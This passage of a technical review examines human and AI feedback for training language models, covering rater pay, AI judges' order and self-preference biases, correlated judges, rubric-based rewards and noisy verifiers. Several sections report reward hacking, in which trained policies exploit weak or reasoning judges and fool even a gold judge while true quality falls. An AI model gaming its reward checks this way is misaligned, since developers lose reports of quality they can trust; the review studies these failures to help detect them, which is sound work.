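Raters in the United States have complained about deadlines and insecure work. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had only three minutes to check one. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning, amid a dispute over pay and conditions.

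These reports are evidence about raters' welfare, and none measured the accuracy of labels. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not more accurate work. Its participants sorted images and solved word puzzles, so the result may not apply to judging chatbots.

Short deadlines are more likely to affect accuracy, since a rater with three minutes cannot check many facts. Wen and colleagues' raters made many errors under such a deadline, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the time limit.

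### Raters who use language models

Paying raters per task rewards speed, which gives them a reason to let a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated, using keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30%. It found that asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

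Neither estimate applies directly to preference labels. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less to gain from using a chatbot. But a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine, which makes cheating harder to detect.

If many raters consulted the same chatbot, their labels would look more reliable than they were. Suppose raters and the chatbot are each right on 75% of comparisons, with independent errors. Two raters who work alone agree 62.5% of the time. If 40% of raters copy the chatbot, 16% of random pairs of raters consist of two who copy and therefore always agree, which raises overall agreement to 68.5%. A developer who assumed independent errors would conclude that the raters were 80% accurate, when their accuracy was still 75%. Screening raters by how often they agree with others would also favour those who copied.

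## How good is AI feedback as a substitute for human raters?

AI raters cost far less than people, and in the best-known comparison, policies trained on their labels did about as well as policies trained on human labels. AI feedback is commonly described as more consistent than human feedback but more biased. AI raters do agree with each other more than people do, although some change many of their verdicts when the order of two responses is swapped. It is harder to tell whether they are more biased, because researchers usually measure their bias against human judgements, which have biases too.

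### How AI feedback is made

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. People still write the principles behind those judgements, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Liu and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and revises it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI rater picks the one that fits the principles better. These choices serve as preference labels, as human choices do in RLHF.

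Developers can also measure how confident an AI rater is. A model asked to reply "A" or "B" gives each letter a probability, which developers can use instead of the final choice. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the two responses in both orders and averaged each response's probabilities. A response that gets 78% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second averages 69%.

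The judge can also score each response. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), who used AI raters to build a preference dataset in Chinese in *TaP*, found that a model scoring responses one at a time often gave similar responses identical scores. So they showed GPT-4 both responses together and had it score each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and the judge marks which ones a response meets:

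reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might include "says at what temperature to call a doctor" (weight 3), "warns against aspirin" (weight 2) and "is easy to follow" (weight 1). A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. A rubric judge can handle questions that have many good answers, unlike a judge that compares an answer with a reference.

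### RLAIF compared with RLHF

The best-known comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). It trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on either human labels or labels from a larger PaLM 2, and human evaluators judged the results.

| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
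| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When human evaluators compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they chose the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Because people judged the results, the AI-trained policy did not succeed merely by scoring well with an AI similar to the one that labeled its training data. But the comparison would miss any mistake that the evaluators shared with both the human and AI raters.

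Jin and colleagues ran a newer but less controlled comparison. They trained ten starting models on each of three Chinese preference datasets, using both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. People labelled one dataset of 16,918 comparisons, and AI raters labelled the other two, which contained 10,735 and 261,874. GPT-4o graded the trained models on AlignBench, a test of Chinese language and reasoning.

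The largest AI-labelled dataset beat the human-labelled one in all 20 cases, but it was 15 times as large. The smaller AI-labelled dataset beat the human-labelled one in all ten cases with DPO but in only five of ten with reinforcement learning. The datasets also differed in their prompts and responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the raters. The grader, GPT-4o, is closely related to GPT-4, which labelled the largest dataset, but DeepSeek-V3, a grader from another company, also favoured that dataset over the human-labelled one in 19 of 20 cases.

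### Agreement among people and models

To test their AI raters, Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models judge the same 300 pairs of responses.

| Raters compared | Range of agreement | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs of models agreed more than 90% of the time and the other two agreed 89.6% of the time, although the paper claims that agreement was always above 90%. Agreement was this high partly because the responses came from 65 models of very different sizes, so in many pairs of responses one was probably much better than the other.

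The students agreed with the models more often than with each other, as we would expect if students make random mistakes and the models make fewer. For example, two students who are each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 79% of pairs, while each would agree with a model that is right 95% of the time on 84% of pairs. If this explanation is correct, the models were better than any one student at identifying the response that the students' shared standard favoured.

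High agreement between models does not show that they are right, because they can share errors. If models all misjudged the same fifth of pairs and each judged 96% of the rest correctly, they would agree with each other on 94% of all pairs but be right on only 77%. Comparing their judgments with people's would expose the shared errors, unless people made them too.

Models and people agree less when responses are similar in quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models score 5,364 responses to 596 prompts on up to six qualities. Three trained people also scored each response. Most of the models' average scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. The rank correlation between human and model scores exceeded 0.4 for helpfulness and completeness, where people agreed with each other most, and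 tended to be lower where they agreed less.

### Order and length

The models in Jin and colleagues' study scored each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores before measuring agreement. AI raters can be much less consistent without this step. Chen and colleagues had three commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, compare their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each model changed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

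When an AI judge's verdict depends on the order of the two responses, showing each pair once in random order turns that dependence into random error. If one source's responses always come first, the error systematically favours or penalises that source. Judging each pair in both orders removes this systematic error but doubles the number of judgements, and the judge still can't choose between the responses in pairs where its verdict changes with the order.

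The evidence of bias is less clear for length. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, models gave higher scores to longer responses, but the link effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for human scores. The models therefore favoured length about as much as the human raters did. If people overvalue length, as some preference labels suggest, the models had the same bias.

### Do models favour their own answers?

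A model that gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. Earlier studies often failed to distinguish the two. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did so with a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = baseline + b × human score + s (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if another model in its family wrote it)

Here b measures how closely the judge follows human scores, s is self-preference and f is family preference. The baseline accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is with all answers. In the researchers' illustration, b is 0.8, s is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

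The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their family, while Llama and Mistral models did not. The effects were small, but the differences in quality were small too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference they measured.

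Noise in the human scores could produce an effect of this size. Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters averaged only 0.28, which implies that the average of three raters has a reliability of just over one half. A regression on a noisy measure of quality underestimates how strongly the judge responds to real quality. Suppose a judge's own answers are truly better by 0.05, and its scores rise with true quality at a slope of b = 0.8. It will then score its own answers 0.04 higher even if it has no self-preference. With a reliability of one half, the regression attributes only 0.02 of this gap to quality and the other 0.02 to self-preference.

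This calculation may be too pessimistic, because alpha tends to be low when nearly all scores are high, and all three people gave the same score 81% of the time. The researchers also repeated the analysis using scores from models outside the judge's family instead of human scores, and got similar results.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler measure. They compared how often a judge preferred its own responses with how often a panel of three other models did:

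self-preference = judge's win rate for its own responses − panel's win rate for the same responses

When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave it 54.5%, so by that measure Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' ratings could suggest that Qwen favored its own answers. To check the panel, people judged 100 pairs from two other models and agreed with it on 74% of them.

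Larger models showed less self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, self-preference was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. One reasoning model with 32 billion parameters overrated itself by 4.8 points and another by 0.6, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model built on the same base. With 500 prompts per test, chance could explain differences this small.

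The result for the smallest model may have little to do with self-preference. If its answers should win only 5% of the time, a judge that guesses at random will still pick them 50% of the time, and the measure will record 45 points of self-preference. The regression avoids this problem because a judge that guesses at random doesn't favor its own answers.

Part of the self-preference effect seems to come from style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same "attractive" style, the base Llama-3.1-8B model's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

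The effect of a judge's self-preference on training depends on where the responses come from. In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for that policy's answers cancels out, though the judge can still favor the responses that most resemble its own writing. The bonus does not cancel in a preference dataset with responses from several models. Jin and colleagues' dataset is vulnerable to this error because GPT-4 wrote a response to every prompt and also supplied the labels.

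### Nine judges with two effective votes

Developers can reduce the effect of one model's peculiarities by combining the verdicts of several models, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites this finding.

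The usual formula for averages shows how this happens. If n judges are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.44 count as only two judges with independent errors. A hundred would still count as fewer than 2.3, because averaging removes only the errors that judges do not share.

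Shared mistakes also make majority votes less accurate, as they do with human raters. If nine judges who are each right 80% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. If each judge instead followed a shared first impression 66% of the time, and that impression was also right 80% of the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.44 and the majority would be right only 81% of the time.

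Similar training data probably explain much of the correlation between models' errors. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning two different models on the same conversations reduced the self-preference of both, from 10.5 to 2.1 points in one case. Models that learn from the same data may write and judge alike, so this remedy could make the errors of a panel of models more correlated.

Giving less weight to judges that duplicate each other may help a little. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. But they also report that in Kohli's study, cleverer ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

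### Predicting when people will disagree

An AI rater that always predicts the majority's choice will agree well with people on average, but its labels don't show which pairs people are divided on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify these cases by asking them what share of human raters would give a particular label. The test items covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and the chatbot comparisons in HelpSteer2.

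The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer to the actual share of raters in 62% of comparisons but were no better at identifying which items divided people.

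Chat models did better when prompted to reason step by step, so reasoning itself was not the problem. The researchers suggest that training on tasks with one correct answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible answers. In a sample of 40 items where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models' predictions were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way. However, only the largest reasoning model had gone through RLVR, while the smaller ones had been trained to imitate its outputs.

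None of the models predicted well what share of raters preferred each response in contested chatbot comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, their average error was 27 percentage points for chat models answering directly, 20 for chat models reasoning step by step and 24 for reasoning models. The true share in these comparisons is always between one-third and two-thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 points. A developer who replaces several human raters with one model therefore loses information about disagreement that the model cannot reliably supply.

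### Training on rubrics

A response can earn an undeserved reward from a rubric because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. The two faults need different remedies, as the fever example shows:

| | Judge misapplies the rubric | Rubric omits something |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The response says "seek help if needed", and the judge credits it with stating a temperature | The response meets every criterion but also recommends a dangerous dose |
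| Warning sign | A stronger judge rejects many of the credited criteria | A stronger judge confirms the criteria, but overall comparisons favour the policy from before training |
| Remedy | A stronger judge or clearer criteria | A better rubric |

In *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical questions, the weak judge accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

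Even at an error rate of about 10%, a judge's mistakes can make up a large share of the apparent improvement. Suppose a policy's responses missed 100 criteria before training and truly meet 15 of them afterward. A judge with the medical error rates credits 14 of those 15 and about nine of the other 85, so nearly 40% of the new credits are wrong. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the share of newly credited medical criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% as training continued. We would expect this rise if real improvements become harder to find and the policy learns to produce responses that the judge wrongly credits.

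With a strong judge, this share did not rise. But when other AI judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had apparently met more of the criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. These judges may have had their own biases, and Gupta and Joshi caution that some studies, including this one, rest on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

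Rubrics can improve when their writer has a reference answer showing what a good response contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026), a policy trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 32.0 for a policy trained with rubrics written without them. Even a judge that applied the weaker rubrics perfectly would not correct for criteria they left out.

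An incomplete rubric doesn't always do much harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which leaving out criteria lowered scores only gradually, while reversing the criteria's meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. The harm probably depends on whether the policy can raise its score by sacrificing something the rubric omits. If a rubric lists facts to include but doesn't penalise false or irrelevant claims, a policy can raise its score by including as many claims as possible. Omitting a quality such as correct spelling may matter little, because worse spelling wouldn't raise the score.

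### Stronger judges and harder-to-detect errors

Judges that reason before giving a score can hide the problem of misapplied criteria instead of fixing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with reasoning and non-reasoning judges, then checked the policies with a separate "gold" judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges at every size tested, and the gold judge could detect it. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that fooled the gold judge too. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses AI judges. A developer who relied on such judges to check the policy would have mistaken the exploit for a large improvement.

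The time a policy takes to start exploiting a judge's bias varies widely. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers deliberately gave rubric judges eight biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that a longer one would reveal. An AI agent audited the training runs without knowing how the judge worked and identified all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias.

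An AI judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor predictor of how good a policy it will train. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge that used a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

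## How much random error in a verifier can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate a lot of random error in a verifier, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In theory, such errors slow learning without changing what the policy eventually learns, but in practice they often lower the final score too, because developers stop training after a fixed number of steps or use a KL penalty.

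### Youden's J

Youden's J, the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, can also be written in terms of the verifier's errors:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative J.

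Gupta and Joshi give error rates from Cai and colleagues for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

J is more informative than accuracy, which depends on how often the policy is right. If a policy solves 5% of problems, a verifier that rejects every answer is 95% accurate. But its J is 0, and the policy can learn nothing from it.

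### Why random error multiplies the signal by J

A perfect verifier gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0, so the gap between them is 1. A verifier with random errors gives right answers an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate. Wrong answers earn an average reward equal to the false positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives J, so

average reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

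The false positive rate raises the reward of every response equally, and GRPO removes this increase by subtracting the group's mean reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem 25% of the time and the language model in the table judges its answers. Right answers get an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones get 0.336, so the overall mean is 0.46. Right answers score 0.38 above the mean and wrong ones 0.13 below it. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, about twice as large.

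If both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the factor by which flipped preference labels shrink the better response's lead.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors can raise or lower. In this example, with large groups, the language model verifier's errors raise it from 0.43 to 0.50. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers then falls to 44% of its size without errors, slightly less than J. The rule-based checker's false negatives lower the standard deviation, and 93% of the gap remains.

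### Does noise change only the speed of learning?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole training run. They treat each problem as a choice among a few lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and track p, the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. With one right and one wrong line of reasoning, GRPO changes p at the rate

change in p per step = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

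where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every factor after the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- If J is zero, there is no average push in either direction, and p changes only by chance.
- If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and the policy learns to answer incorrectly.

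When J is positive, p never settles at a value between 0 and 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that a noisy verifier leads to the same end point as a perfect one, only more slowly. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

Their equation implies that random verifier error slows training most over the last few percentage points of success rate. Suppose a verifier reverses 25% of its verdicts at random, which gives a J of 0.5. Raising the policy's success rate on a problem from 13% to 90% then takes 2.3 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and raising it from 13% to 99% takes 4.4 times as many. When a policy is nearly always right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the remaining differences. Random false negatives keep the standard deviation large, so this amplification is lost.

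The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The policy sometimes produces a right answer.** If it never does, there is nothing for training to reinforce, however accurate the verifier is.
- **Errors are random.** The policy cannot learn to trigger them.
- **Chance averages out.** Training takes small steps, and the groups are large enough for luck to have little effect.
- **Nothing holds the policy back.** There is no KL penalty, and training can continue indefinitely.

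To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly reversing some of the unit tests' verdicts. They used 10,239 problems, eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows results on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs.

| Youden's J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
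| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores were still far apart, so they do not show whether training with a noisy verifier would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which score zero if they exceed the length limit. These extra false negatives would lower J further.

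At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite their theory's predictions about late training as support, but these support the opposite conclusion, because they imply that a policy should improve faster near the end of training if the verifier has no false negatives.

The policy's low success rate at the start of training is a better explanation. When most answers are wrong, false positives affect more of the rewards than false negatives do, and they obscure the few right answers. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight answers, a 70% false negative rate shrinks the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers to 33% of what it would be with an error-free verifier. A 70% false positive rate shrinks it to 27%.

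### Flipping the reward for whole questions

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for entire questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%. Training without errors raised it to 75.9%. J was 0.2 with the reversed rewards, but the policy made 95% of the gain it made with clean rewards. When rewards were reversed for half of the questions, J was zero and the policy did not learn.

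Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory less well. It collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4. Noise may not have been the only cause, because the same model can be unstable even with clean rewards. In the code experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), the model reached a score of 0.66 with an error-free verifier, then fell to 0.51 by the end of training.

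### Four ways to make the same number of errors

Plesner and colleagues tested whether it matters how errors are spread. They trained models on 374 short Python problems and tested them on 90 others. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, giving a 16 × 3 grid of test results. The researchers reversed 10% of results in four ways: for the whole grid at once, for one test across all 16 programs, for one program across all three tests, or for each result separately. They drew new errors each time a problem came up.

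| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole grid | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One program, all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by all 16 programs did little harm, while errors that affected programs separately lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. The size of these differences is uncertain because the settings with no errors and with whole grids reversed had three to six runs each, but the others had only one or two.

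The researchers then varied how often they reversed the whole grid for Qwen3 8B. They averaged two evaluations near the end of each run and compared the result with error-free training.

| Chance of reversing the grid | Youden's J | Change in score, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
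| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The small losses at error rates up to 20% are encouraging, but the intervals allow for a loss of nearly 3 points, or 4 at the 5% error rate that the researchers also tested. The intervals reflect only differences between runs on the same 90 problems, so results on new problems are even less certain. At a 50% error rate, the runs ended very differently, which the average doesn't show. The policy also had one reliable reward signal at every error rate, because the researchers never reversed the penalty for failing to produce a block of code.

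The measured effect of verifier errors also depends on the metric. In two runs at a 40% error rate, the share of problems solved on the first attempt peaked at 76%, compared with 81% without errors. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts peaked at 89% both with and without errors. The errors seem to have made the policy less consistent without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

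A small test on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. Qwen3 8B's best score was 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups, up from 54.0% before training. The researchers ran each setting only once.

### Language models as verifiers

Training tolerates artificial errors better than the errors of real judges. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished with a true score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

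Both judges accepted more than 90% of passing results, so false negatives do not explain the difference. The smaller judge was more often wrong when it predicted a pass, which could be partly because the policy trained with it wrote more bad programs for it to misjudge. One run per judge is not enough to identify the cause. But a rising judge score alongside a falling true score is typical of overoptimisation, which random errors do not produce.

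### Why some studies find much larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi argue that this need not contradict the theory, because the experiment used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. It also introduced errors independently for each response.

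When the number of training steps is fixed, the effect of a noisy verifier depends on how quickly the policy would learn with clean rewards. If it would reach its best score in a fifth of the steps, a verifier with a J of 0.2 may have time to bring it close to the same score. If it would still be improving at the last step, the same verifier will leave it well short of the score it would reach with clean rewards. Slower learning could explain both the small loss Lv and colleagues found and the larger losses in Rad and colleagues' experiment.

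**KL penalties.** A KL penalty can turn slower learning into a permanent loss. With plain rewards, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy starts out right 20% of the time and τ is 0.2:

| Youden's J | Right answers under the ideal policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0 | 20% |

Further training would not help, because the KL penalty balances the weaker reward at these points. Multiplying τ by J would restore the clean result, at least if the error rates are the same for every problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the exact figures, but Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's end point also depends on J when there is a KL penalty. Neither their experiment nor the one by Plesner and colleagues used a KL penalty.

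If a verifier reverses its verdict on every response in a group, every advantage changes sign. In the multiplication example, the correct answer, 408, would get −1.73 instead of +1.73, and each wrong answer would get +0.58 instead of −0.58. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage still has the correct sign and is 80% as large as it would be without errors.

Errors on individual responses can also create differences between responses that should get the same reward. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are right. Error-free rewards are identical and produce no update, and the same is true if every reward is reversed. But if the verifier makes an independent mistake on 10% of responses, there is an 81% chance that it rejects at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that right answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. These false signals cancel out on average,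 but they make each update noisier. They also become more common as the policy improves, because more prompts then have only right answers.

Even when errors affect whole groups, error rates alone do not determine how noisy the updates are. Suppose one verifier has a 10% chance of reversing all its verdicts in a group. It preserves the clean advantages in 90% of groups and reverses them in 10%. A second verifier has a 10% chance of rejecting all the right answers in a group and, independently, a 10% chance of accepting all the wrong ones. It preserves the advantages in 81% of groups, reverses them in 1% and erases them in 18%. Both verifiers have a J of 0.8 and the same average advantage, but the second produces half the variance.

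El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit how much an update can gain by changing a response's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Some of the larger losses may therefore be due partly to the training set-up and not only to the verifier.

### Correcting for known error rates

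If a developer knows a verifier's error rates, a simple formula makes its rewards right on average. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

For the language-model verifier on MATH-500, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. But this correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by J magnifies random variation, by a factor of ten if J is 0.1.

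Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights each accepted response by that rate and each rejected response by that rate minus 1, which gives +0.104 and −0.896 for the rule-based checker. The checker accepts 89.6% of right answers, so the weights on right answers average to zero. Every wrong answer gets −0.896, which makes wrong answers less likely and therefore right answers more likely.

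Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. If the language model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections, about 60 of the 400 are false negatives, and the estimated rate is 60 / 660, or 9%. This assumes that the language model is right and that the checker has no false positives.

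The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

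The correction raised results by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. When the small model could overturn rejections but the updates were not corrected, three of the four policies did worse than with the checker alone. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues' own correction gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models, whose error rates had been estimated from labelled examples.

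It is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rates. If errors are random, uncorrected updates already point in the right direction on average, and a correction mainly restores their size relative to the KL penalty. Cai and colleagues also leave GRPO's usual normalisation out of the corrected runs because it would cancel either correction, and this change could itself affect the results.

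The same doubt applies to their test with errors that depended on the answer's format. The false positive rate was 20%, and the false negative rate was 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for unusual ones. J was therefore positive for both kinds of format, but training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Both corrections assume the same error rates for every answer, which was false in this test, so much of the improvement may come from the change in normalisation.

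The forward correction is also less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong estimates, the forward correction's results barely changed, while the backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high. Neither correction has been shown to work reliably against wrong answer keys or errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

### The dispute over random rewards

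A verifier that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found an exception. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on problems from the newer AIME 2025 competition.

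Researchers have proposed three explanations.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens habits that the model already has. Clipping can favour common habits even when rewards are random. If it stops rewarding increases in a word's probability beyond a relative 20%, it can restrain a word with a probability of 1%, but not one with a probability of 90%, which can rise by at most 11% before reaching certainty. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which may help it solve problems. Plesner and colleagues' algebra supports part of this account. When rewards are reversed half the time, the average update is zero within the clipping limits but can be nonzero outside them.

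The model may have seen the test problems during training, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. Random rewards might then help the model recall answers without improving its reasoning. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen.

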